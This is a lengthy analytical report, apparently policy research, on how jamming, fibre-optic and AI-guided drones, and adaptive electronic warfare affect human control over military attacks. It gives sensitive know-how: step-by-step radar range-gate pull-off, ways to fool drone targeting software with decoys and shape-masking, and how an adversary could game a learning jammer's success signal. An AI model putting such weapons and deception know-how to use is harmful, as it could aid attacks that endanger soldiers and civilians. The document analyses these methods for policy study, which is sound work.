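The simplest fix for a jammed link is to change frequency. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies because the company had built it to early-2010s US military requirements for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. Russian jamming cut the X2's communications and ruined its reputation among Ukrainian troops. Skydio staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a drone that resists jamming better. Euromaidan Press' *Leader of Russia’s most elite drone unit identified* (2025) mentions that rapid frequency shifts also help Russian drones get past Ukrainian jamming.

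Changing frequency doesn't affect the human checkpoint, since the pilot has the same control on the new frequency as on the old one. But a jammer can adapt too, sometimes far faster than a crew could, and if it covers the whole band, the drone has no clear frequency to switch to.

A relay also leaves the checkpoint in place. A second drone circles overhead and passes signals between the pilot and the attacking drone. At 200 m, it has a line of sight of about 62 km to a drone flying at 1 m over flat ground, which largely solves the horizon problem. A relay helps less against a jammer at the target. If the relay is 2 km from the attacking drone and the jammer is 250 m away from it, the jammer's signal arrives 64 times stronger with equal transmitters. CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable, and the enemy can shoot them down.

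Some drones fly through the jamming. The VGI-9, a guidance module that manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used, shows the pilot how strong the interference is. The pilot can then switch on a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The human checkpoint is suspended during that stretch and resumes afterwards. Cruise mode works well against a jammer on the way to the target, but badly against one next to it.

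### Fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a reel of thin glass fibre as it flies, and its video and control signals travel through the fibre instead of by radio. Radio jamming does not affect the link, and hills do not block it because the signal follows the cable. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes these drones as effectively unjammable, with a "crystal-clear video feed". The pilot can examine the target until impact and steer away in the last second. This arguably allows better human control than an ordinary FPV drone does even without jamming, since many of those still send poor analogue video.

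Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* reports that Ukrainian troops recorded the first combat use of these drones in the Sumy region in autumn 2024, and that they later appeared along the entire front. The Atlantic Council says they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before the withdrawal of March 2025. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company and formerly chaired Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on software for the last stretch of the flight, while Russia chose fibre, which was simpler and had proved far more effective.

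Ukraine has since bought fibre-optic drones in bulk. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports Ministry of Defence figures of 374,000 supplied through central contracts in 2025, and more than 92% of that number, about 344,000, in under four months by April 2026. That is a pace of roughly a million a year. But Ihor Raikov, who heads the drone service of the National Guard's Khartiia unit, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that direct state supply meets up to about a third of demand. The rest comes from a subsidised marketplace, unit budgets or soldiers' own money.

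The share of all drones that are fibre-optic is harder to establish. The Unmanned Systems Forces told RBC-Ukraine in 2025 that fibre-optic drones made up about 15 to 20% of Russian FPVs. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts them at 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones, figures best treated as rough estimates.

The cable limits the drone's range and payload. Ukrainska Pravda gives a typical working range of 15 to 25 km, although RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 km. A longer cable needs a heavier reel, which leaves less weight for the warhead. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* adds that these drones are slower and harder to fly, perform worse in extreme weather, and can fail if the cable is damaged. The cable also limits how far back the launch site can be. A crew that launches from 10 km behind the front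 with a 20 km cable can reach only 10 km past the front.

Within those limits, an army can use fibre-optic drones to keep a human in control despite jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian "sleeper" drones that lie beside supply roads, connected to their pilots by cable, until a possible target approaches. The pilots have time to look and decide not to attack. The case for handing the attack to software is strongest beyond the cable's reach, or where the cable is too heavy or in short supply.

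### Terminal guidance moves the approval earlier

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and onboard software flies the drone into it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its module to CSIS. The pilot finds a moving truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps refining the truck's outline as the view changes. The drone can track and steer without a link to the pilot, so a jammer at the target no longer stops it, provided the pilot locks on from outside the jammed area.

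The human checkpoint moves from impact to lock-on. The table shows how much earlier lock-on comes for a drone flying at 25 m/s, and how far a person walking at 1.5 m/s could get before impact.

| Distance at lock-on | Time without a pilot if the link is down | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 s | 18 m |
| 500 m | 20 s | 30 m |
| 1 km | 40 s | 60 m |
| 2 km | 80 s | 120 m |

The 500 m row matches the current module from The Fourth Law, as NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes it. CSIS gives 300 m as the earlier recognition range, 1 km as the average in combat and 2 km in the best conditions. A longer range makes the drone harder to jam, but it also means the approval is older when the drone strikes. At 2 km, a pedestrian has time to walk up to the truck after anyone's last chance to stop the attack.

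This is still a much tighter authorisation than an Aegis doctrine statement, because a person has looked at one particular object and approved an attack on it. If the link survives, the VGI-9 also lets pilots make small corrections during the final approach, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV lost its link but still hit a Russian tank that a person had chosen beforehand.

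However, the operator's approval only controls what the drone hits if the software keeps tracking the approved target. A soldier named Bohdan, whose unit tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground. If the software loses a truck and locks onto a similar object nearby, the drone attacks something nobody approved.

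### How often guided drones hit

CSIS reports that software for the final approach raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It also puts the success rate at 10–15% for most missions with small, cheap FPVs and 30–50% for very skilled pilots. The software would therefore roughly double the success rate of very skilled pilots and help ordinary ones far more. CSIS summarises the gain as "three to four times", but its ranges imply more, since going from 10% to 70% is a sevenfold increase and going from 20% to 80% is a fourfold one.

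These figures are interviewees' estimates, not measurements. CSIS says that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. The companies sell the modules and the armed forces were asking for more of them, so neither group was neutral, though soldiers have little reason to praise equipment that fails them. It is also unclear whether the estimates cover all flights or only those that reach lock-on. If half of all drones crash or lose contact before the pilot finds a target, a module that hits 75% of the time after lock-on succeeds on 37.5% of all flights. A hit means the drone arrived within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

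An army would want to buy the modules even if CSIS's interviewees had greatly exaggerated how much they help. RBC-Ukraine's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield* reports that The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the cost of a typical FPV. If the module makes a drone 10% more expensive, it pays for itself once the success rate rises by a tenth, for example from 15% to 16.5%.

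The number of drones that carry such software is even less certain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. There is no comparable count for 2026. McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist, writes that reliable numbers are unavailable, and that reports suggest a small percentage of the millions of drones used by both sides have carried it. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes terminal guidance as widely adopted, on FPVs from 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones from 2026. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units fly The Fourth Law's drone.

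The number of drones with terminal guidance can grow greatly and still be a small share of Ukraine's production. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the country's production capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. If the industry used all of that capacity and one drone in twenty had terminal guidance, it would produce 400,000 guided drones a year, 40 times the 2024 order.

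### Software that chooses the target

Some drones also pick the target themselves, which removes the human checkpoint for each attack. People still decide where to send the drone and what its software can recognise. These decisions authorise attacks in advance, and people can make them well or badly.

The Ukrainian interceptor Octopus is one of the easier autonomous weapons to justify. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief says its makers designed it to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. During a raid, there may be little else in that part of the sky for it to hit, as with a Phalanx gun on the open ocean. Autonomous attacks on ground targets are harder to justify because those targets are among civilians and many resemble civilian objects.

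The best-documented ground attack took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and killed three civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to the area of the station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks.

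The American reporters saw Nvidia minicomputers inside two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed from a photograph that the device was one of its products. The recovered drones had no antennas for remote control, which alone would prove little because a drone on a preset route does not need one either. Ukrainian specialists also found terrain images and code in the module, which the Russians had not encrypted. They concluded that the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

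The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the findings to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. The findings are good evidence that Russia is testing AI-controlled drone software, but somewhat weaker evidence about the three deaths, since the analysis of the code comes from one side in the war and the intact drones came from other attacks. Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

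Evidence for earlier use is weaker. McAuliffe says that Russia fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in early 2025, and that versions from late that year lacked external communications hardware. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* traces the claim that the V2U selects its own targets to Ukrainian military intelligence. The objection about preset routes applies here too. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded in June 2025 that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets without human help. Bondar had said much the same that March in Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Either the V2U was an exception that ISW and Bondar missed, or its early versions did less than Ukrainian intelligence believed.

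Most Ukrainian examples are claims by people with a reason to make them. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that selected its target without contact with a pilot, and that the drone was not yet in mass production. Reports also describe autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but McAuliffe notes that they may have followed a prewritten program. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), members of the Khartiia brigade described Bumblebee drones that can operate with or without a pilot, even under jamming. A drone that flies without a pilot does not necessarily choose its own target, so their account does not establish whether Bumblebee drones do.

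UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* shows how loosely people use the assurance that an operator is still involved. An expert tells the Ukrainian agency that operators will remain necessary in the short and medium term, but also that a drone that has lost contact can search for and identify its target by itself if the operator first guided it to the right area. That is nearly the arrangement investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, where an operator took part but nobody approved the target.

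The work behind an advance authorisation also varies a great deal. A pilot of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that he usually receives a 15 to 20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images, radar data and a minute-by-minute schedule. In 2025 a person still flew most of the final approach. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) gives the defence ministry's more recent account, in which drones switch to autonomous control for the final approach and their software identifies military equipment in the video. If the plan names one refinery and the software only finds the right part of it, people have still chosen what to attack. A drone that goes looking for anything shaped like a propane tank gives them much less say. (British officials are considering whether to stop requiring that a person always choose the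 target, as Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports, and American policy has a clause on lost links.)

### Rubicon hunts the pilots

The radio signal pilots use to control a drone can also reveal their position to the enemy. Rubicon, a Russian drone organisation founded in August 2024, systematically exploits this. Forces News' *Hunting hunters* describes how it intercepts operators' signals and then tracks down their positions. prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, citing the *Financial Times*, says Rubicon can detect operators up to 10 km from the front.

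*Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, puts Rubicon at about 1,450 people in March 2025 and roughly 5,000 a year later. The planned size of a standard detachment grew from 149 people to 474. Each detachment now has two radio reconnaissance teams, two electronic warfare teams and dozens of attack drone crews. Rubicon lowered its recruitment standards to fill the posts, which has reduced quality somewhat.

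Rob Lee, an FPRI analyst who often visits the Ukrainian front, gives the most alarming figure for Rubicon's effect. He says in RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. The Cipher Brief essay repeats the number. The figure covers one unnamed brigade in one place, with no count of its operators, so it shows how bad a week can get but can't establish what is typical. Data from LostArmour, a pro-Kremlin site that tracks strikes, supports the general pattern. The site counted more than 25% of Rubicon's strikes as attacks on drones and another 15% as attacks on radar, communications and electronic warfare equipment.

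If a brigade loses 70% of its pilots, each remaining pilot has more than three times as much work. Terminal guidance reduces the effect of such losses because replacements need less training. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV well by hand takes long practice. Ukrainian crews have also begun to hide better, change launch sites and target Russian operators in turn.

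Ukraine is short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief essay cites Fedorov's disclosure that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and says front-line units had 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Fedorov said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". In the near term he wanted pilots to fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, and his final aim was full autonomy.

These two aims affect the checkpoint very differently. A pilot in Lviv is safe from Rubicon and can still decline to attack, but the signal has to cross the country and then make the same last hop to the drone that Russian jammers already attack. Unless a cable or terminal guidance covers that hop, moving the pilot doesn't protect the link. Full autonomy protects both the pilot and the link. The Fourth Law hopes that a pilot will only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map, and that the drone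 will then complete the mission in radio silence. Without a signal, Rubicon would have nothing to trace, but the crew could not call the drone back.

Fibre is a partial alternative here too. A crew that controls its drone through a cable sends no control signal for radio reconnaissance to pick up. But it still has to work within cable range, where the enemy can spot its vehicles and launches, and Rubicon looks for crews there. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* says that Rubicon's detachments concentrate on targets more than 6 miles behind the line.

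### How to fool a drone without a pilot

CSIS is inconsistent about how well AI handles deception. It says in its summary that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, but later lists inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition, and says they confuse both algorithms and people. The second account is easier to believe, because CSIS also recommends retraining the software regularly as the enemy changes its tricks. Retraining takes time; the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone. If updating image recognition takes as long, a new kind of decoy could work for about a week against every drone that runs the same software.

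Decoys also make hit rates harder to interpret. Suppose a guided drone hits what it locks on to 75% of the time, and half of the apparent tanks in an area are inflatable. If nobody can tell them apart, only 37.5% of attacks hit a real tank, even though the guidance works as well as before. Pilots can be fooled too, but a pilot who sees a tank deflate may warn the rest of the unit the same day, which is impossible for a drone that chooses its own targets and sends nothing back.

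Once a drone has locked on, the target's crew can try to break the tracking. CSIS says that fog, rain, snow and darkness can make ordinary cameras and infrared sensors much less effective. Smoke should do the same to an ordinary camera, though this is an inference from the effects of weather, not a test result. Even through smoke, a drone that holds its last course may still hit a parked vehicle.

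Ukraine learned from the unencrypted module what the Russian drones look for. The Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that residents of Zaporizhzhia have begun to hang slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks so that the software will not recognise their shape. It is unclear whether the sheets work, but the idea is sound, and they cost much less than a jammer. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, partly to stop Russia from copying it, and this should also make it harder to work out what their drones will attack.

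An army that knows which shapes the other side's drones are looking for can also place those shapes near civilians or the other side's own troops. The UNN expert warned that, even without enemy involvement, a drone on a 200 km flight could go wrong and endanger friendly forces or civilians. Nobody could stop either attack by radio, whereas a pilot with a working link may notice a queue of cars at the pumps and turn away.

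## Radar against jammer: contests that run in microseconds

Jammers attack radars as well as drone links, and air defence crews get most of their picture of the sky from radar. The contest between radar and jammer is far too fast for a person to join. A radar pulse travels at the speed of light, so it reaches an aircraft 30 km away and returns in 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). A fast human reaction takes about 200 milliseconds, a thousand times as long, and in that time a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second sends 200 of them.

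Nobody can approve each pulse, and no armed force tries to. The usual justification is that the machine only chooses how to jam or overcome jamming, while people still decide whether to kill. That is reassuring only if the electronic contest leaves them enough time and accurate information to decide.

### How a jammer moves a target

A radar sends out a pulse and measures how long the echo takes to return:

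> distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Each microsecond between a radar's pulse and its echo corresponds to 150 m of distance to the target. Because the echo is very faint, the radar compares incoming signals with a copy of the pulse it sent (matched filtering) and adds up the results over many pulses. It also measures the Doppler shift, the small change in frequency caused by the target's motion, to calculate how fast the target is approaching or receding. Once the radar is tracking a target, it examines only a narrow window of time around the expected echo and moves that window as the target moves.

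IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* describes three ways to jam a radar. Spot jamming concentrates noise on the radar's frequency. Barrage jamming spreads noise over a wide band, so it still works if the radar changes frequency, but it is weaker at each frequency. Deception jamming uses a digital radio frequency memory, a device that records the radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy.

One well-known deception is range-gate pull-off:

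1. The aircraft's jammer copies each pulse and returns it almost immediately, at higher power than the echo. The radar's tracking window settles on the copy.
2. The jammer then delays each copy by 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) more than the last. That shifts the apparent aircraft by 30 cm per pulse, or 300 m per second.
3. After five seconds, the false aircraft is 1.5 km further from the radar than the real one, and the window has followed it.
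4. The jammer stops. The window is now empty, and the radar has to search for the aircraft again.

The jammer has to copy each pulse very quickly, because if the first copies come back even a few microseconds late, they appear hundreds of metres behind the aircraft and may miss the tracking window. A person can choose this technique before the flight or switch the jammer off, but can't take part in the copying.

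Each side can answer the other by changing its signal:

| The radar's change | Effect on the jammer | The jammer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| New frequency for each pulse | Spot jamming hits the old frequency | Spread the noise over the whole band, or copy every pulse afresh |
| New shape for each pulse | Old recordings no longer pass the matched filter | Copy each new pulse, which usually limits it to false targets further away than itself |
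| Check whether the change in distance fits the Doppler shift | A false target that drifts away at 300 m/s has the wrong shift | Alter the copy's frequency too, by 20 kHz against a 10 GHz radar |
| Stop transmitting and take a bearing on the jammer | The jamming reveals where it comes from | Go silent, or let a decoy do the jamming |

An engineer quoted in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* says adaptive radars can use a new waveform for every transmission. The jammer then has to respond to signals its side has never seen.

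### From stored libraries to learning in flight

Most military aircraft rely on a library of known radar and jammer signals. Specialists compile the US Air Force's version, called a mission data file. In flight, the aircraft's equipment matches an incoming signal against the library and applies the countermeasure that someone has stored for it.

This worked while radars changed slowly. During the Cold War, sending a new signal to a laboratory, devising a fix and returning it to the field could take weeks or months, according to DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024). But an enemy can now change a digital radar's signal through software, perhaps in the middle of a war. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the Air Force, concludes that Air Force systems need to detect a change and respond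 within seconds to minutes.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started work on this much earlier. In July 2010 it asked industry for proposals for Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) reported. BLADE was for jamming radio communications. Two years later, DARPA asked for proposals for Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), which was for jamming radars.

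DARPA divides ARC's task into four steps. The system isolates an unknown radar's signal from the others, works out what threat the radar poses, creates and transmits a countermeasure, and assesses whether it worked. The last step allows the system to learn. A jammer has no access to the enemy's screen, so it has to infer success from the radar's behaviour. If a radar stops tracking and goes back to searching, for example, the jamming has probably worked.

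Trial and error alone would be too slow. Haigh, an engineer who helped to develop the field, says in the lecture *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026) that each transceiver has more than 1,000 adjustable settings. Even 20 on-off settings allow about a million combinations, and trying each for a tenth of a second would take 29 hours. The software therefore has to estimate from a few trials how the untried combinations would perform. One method Haigh suggests is to train a large neural network before the mission, freeze most of it, and retrain only the last layer in flight. Ideally the system would learn from a single observation, because a rare radar mode may get the crew killed the first time it appears.

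In February 2016, an aircraft with BLADE equipment flew against communications systems that its developers had given it almost no information about. Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, told Defense News that the test succeeded but would not give a success rate (*Pentagon looks to adaptive EW systems to thwart future adversaries*, 2016). RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), a company account, says that BLADE dealt with new threats "in minutes, not months". ARC's flight test was due in 2018.

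"Microseconds" therefore describes pulse handling much better than learning. Haigh puts decision speed in these systems at "milliseconds or faster", but as a general characteristic of the field, not as a test result. If a system needs several minutes to develop a new technique, an operator with a working link could check it before its first use, but if the system needs only milliseconds, the operator can only set limits beforehand.

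A radar can use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose frequencies that a jammer will miss. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) reports that many such methods need too many trials for real-time use, and that some assume knowledge about the jammer that a radar in combat wouldn't have.

### What armed forces have fielded

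The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people still write most of the responses, though faster than before. The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which updates the libraries, had a "moonshot" goal of three hours per update. In June 2024 its commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, said that more than half of its systems had met or beaten that goal. Breaking Defense calculated that this meant at least 35 of about 70 systems. It also quotes him as saying that equipment that decides on responses at the front was "still a few years away". One obstacle is that retraining advanced models takes more computing power than fits in a pod under a wing. Haigh disagrees about the hardware, arguing in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) that engineers can fit a model to the device they have, and that procurement rules and poor data sharing are bigger obstacles.

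Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, wanted machines to take over some of the work but was "not sold yet" on the tools industry offered, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. The wing was still validating and verifying mission data files in March 2026, when visiting senior commanders watched it do so, according to DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026).

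The Angry Kitten pod is an example of current jamming technology. Engineers built it to imitate enemy jammers in training, and by March 2026 a reserve test centre had permission to take it into a combat theatre. DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026) explains that people still have to program changes to the pod's techniques, but government programmers can do this in days, where a contractor would have taken months.

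More autonomous systems have mostly appeared in tests. In March, *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the two American companies had linked their software in a simulation with real hardware. In April, L3Harris (2026) said its autonomous system had located and jammed transmitters in a demonstration. Soha's *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*, a Vietnamese report from July, describes a first live flight in which the software rerouted drones around electronic threats without human intervention. These are all company claims, and steering around a known threat is easier than inventing a signal to defeat an unknown one.

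The Air Force is also developing cognitive electronic warfare, its term for systems that learn during the mission. HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare* lists a request of $44.3 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The most advanced claim about a system already in use comes from a supplier's press release carried by CoastTV, which says that AI software on Air National Guard F-16s identifies and ranks threats. This is AI for recognising signals, and although secret programmes may have gone further, there is no good public evidence that any air force routinely lets a jammer learn new techniques in combat.

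### Does the machine only decide how to jam?

Tilghman gives the best-known defence of full autonomy here. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he argues that "we're not asking AI to control a lethal system", and that the system can correct a bad decision almost immediately. He adds that the autonomy has to stay "within the right constrained profile".

Nobody could choose a response to every radar pulse by hand, and a jammer that tries a useless technique usually wastes only a fraction of a second. Automation can also give people more time. A speaker quoted in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* warned that unfamiliar emitters can be lethal in less than a minute. A library update that arrives three hours later is no use to a pilot facing one. If software jams the radar at once, the pilot may survive long enough to work out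 what the radar belongs to and decide whether to attack it.

An approaching aircraft that carries a noise jammer can get closer before a defender's radar detects it. The radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the pulse has to travel out and back, while the jammer's noise travels one way and weakens only with the square. As the aircraft approaches, the echo therefore grows faster than the noise, until the radar can detect it at the burn-through range. Four times as much noise halves that range.

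In this invented example, the aircraft flies at 300 m/s, an operator needs 10 seconds for each decision, and all the other steps of an interception take 50 seconds.

| | Noise spread over a wide band | Same power on a quarter of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-through range | 40 km | 20 km |
| Time until the aircraft is overhead | 133 s | 67 s |
| Left for human decisions | 83 s | 17 s |
| Decisions in time | 8 | 1 |

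To do this, the jammer needs only a better estimate of where the radar is transmitting, not more power. Software that improves the estimate within milliseconds can leave the operator time for only one of eight decisions. The radar detects the aircraft later, so the operator has less time even though the aircraft flies no faster.

Deception can leave the crew with a believable track in the wrong place, whereas noise at least warns them that something is there and shows roughly where it comes from. Deception can also target the software that interprets the signal. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) considers radars that use neural networks to classify jamming. Small changes to the jamming signal can make such a network misclassify it with high confidence, and the radar may then misidentify or lose the target. The paper also says that existing attacks of this kind are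 limited by what real radio equipment can physically do, so it is evidence that the weakness is plausible but not that attacks on it work in war.

The libraries influence decisions to kill, since mission data files help an F-35 distinguish friend from foe. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had relied on a much too broad stored definition. If a system revises such definitions during a mission, an operator may approve an attack on something labeled "hostile" without knowing that the label's meaning has changed since the last test.

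Aegis may be moving in this direction. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* says that machine learning on each ship will let the combat system adapt without a lengthy software upgrade. That should help against new drones that appear before an upgrade could get through months of certification. But the crew's doctrine statements depend on how the system classifies what it detects. If the classifier changed at sea, it would be still harder to predict how those statements interact, even if nobody had edited them.

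Jamming can also get people killed even if the jamming side fires no weapon. In Breaking Defense's *Army will seek new airborne jammer, lightweight ground EW in 2026* (2025), Laurence Mixon, a senior US Army official, warns that "once you emit, you are a target". Software that triggers a transmission may attract a missile to its own crew. Jamming the enemy's communications can also disable their human checkpoint, as may have happened to the Tor operator near Tehran. Tilghman's point about quick correction doesn't cover these cases, because changing the signal a second later cannot recall a missile that someone else has already fired.

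### Limits before the flight and review after it

People have the most influence before take-off. Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes how the Air Force detects an enemy's emissions, analyses their effect, reprograms the mission data and sends the new files to units. The staff who do this can compare sources and test a file before anyone depends on it. But they are also under pressure to work faster. A three-hour deadline leaves them much less time to check than the old schedule of months, and Fenner hoped to go faster still with fewer people involved.

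Commanders can also restrict where, when and how a jammer transmits. American forces keep a restricted frequency list, which includes distress channels, important friendly links and enemy channels that intelligence staff want to keep monitoring. For a learning system, the safest arrangement is to enforce the list outside the part that learns. The software may propose any signal, but a separate filter blocks forbidden frequencies, directions or power levels before they reach the antenna. This is another form of advance authorisation, and engineers can test it fairly thoroughly because the filter stays the same however much the learner changes.

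Even a signal that the filter permits might disrupt a friendly radar that arrived after the planners had finished, or provoke another machine into a response that neither side planned. The learner is difficult to test in advance because it will change, which is also what makes it useful. Haigh therefore wants testers to examine the learning process as well as the finished model. They would check how quickly the learner adapts to new signals, how it handles poor data, and whether it can detect when its own confidence is low.

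An enemy could also exploit the way the system measures success. If the software counts a technique as successful whenever the enemy radar goes quiet, a radar crew that noticed this could switch off each time a particular technique appeared, training the jammer to prefer it. The crew could then turn on a second radar that the technique doesn't affect. Before the missile arrived, the jammer would have recorded a run of successes while staying within every rule about frequencies and power.

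Review after the flight is the best chance to catch such a mistake. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect that people will be able to analyse most machine-speed engagements only in hindsight, and want military systems to record which inputs led to which actions. A complete record is hard to keep in radio systems. Haigh gives the example that they may handle a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data a minute, which would come to 120 petabytes over a two-hour flight. The recorder has to discard nearly all of it, so reviewers can check only what someone decided beforehand to keep.

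They also need to decide what to do with the techniques a jammer learns in flight. If the unit wipes the jammer's memory after landing, an enemy can surprise the next aircraft with the same signal, but if it keeps everything, the next crew flies with techniques that nobody has examined. A unit could load new techniques only after specialists have checked them, which restores a human decision and gives people time to make it, provided that the next flight can wait.

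## Dogfights and robot units: what human approval costs in tests

Missile and gun shots can show what a force loses by requiring human approval, because it can choose to make each shot wait for a person, whereas nobody approves individual radar pulses in electronic warfare. The best evidence for the hyperwar thesis would be a contest between two forces with the same machines, in which only one side had to wait, but there is no such contest in the public record. The closest examples are a simulated dogfight and a study of simulated ground robots, both from 2020, and a few more recent flights and missile shots.

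### Software against a fighter pilot

DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had each written a program, called an agent, to fly a simulated F-16 in combat within visual range. Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that the agents first flew against five algorithms from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and later fought one another. Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, won. Its agent then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0. According to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, the pilot did not score a hit.

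If the software and the pilot had been equally good, the software would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the pilot never scored a hit, but the result covers only one pilot.

The simulation also favoured the software. The simulator gave the agent the other aircraft's exact position and movement, whereas a real fighter relies on its sensors and the pilot's eyes for this information. The agent also made head-on gun attacks at close range, which training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide, so Banger had little practice against them. In a real aircraft, though, the software would gain an advantage, because hard turns can make a human pilot black out.

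A bigger problem for judging human approval is that both sides could fire whenever they liked. The trial tested who flew and aimed better, with each side facing one target known to be hostile. A person who loses that contest may still be able to tell the software which aircraft to attack.

DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, still concluded that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, according to the Center for Public Integrity. He said so in the speech that opened the competition, before the software had fought the pilot.

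DARPA and the Air Force then put such software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 it flew dogfights over California against a human-flown F-16. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the software off, though DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won. The flights are good evidence that software can manoeuvre a real fighter close to another without hitting it.

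Helsing, a German defence company, tested its Centaur agent for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots are too far apart to see each other. Saab's Gripen E fighter handed control to Centaur in tests over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E*, reports that Centaur carried out complex manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire on a crewed Gripen D. But Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the first two tests used a simulator and only the third involved a crewed opponent.

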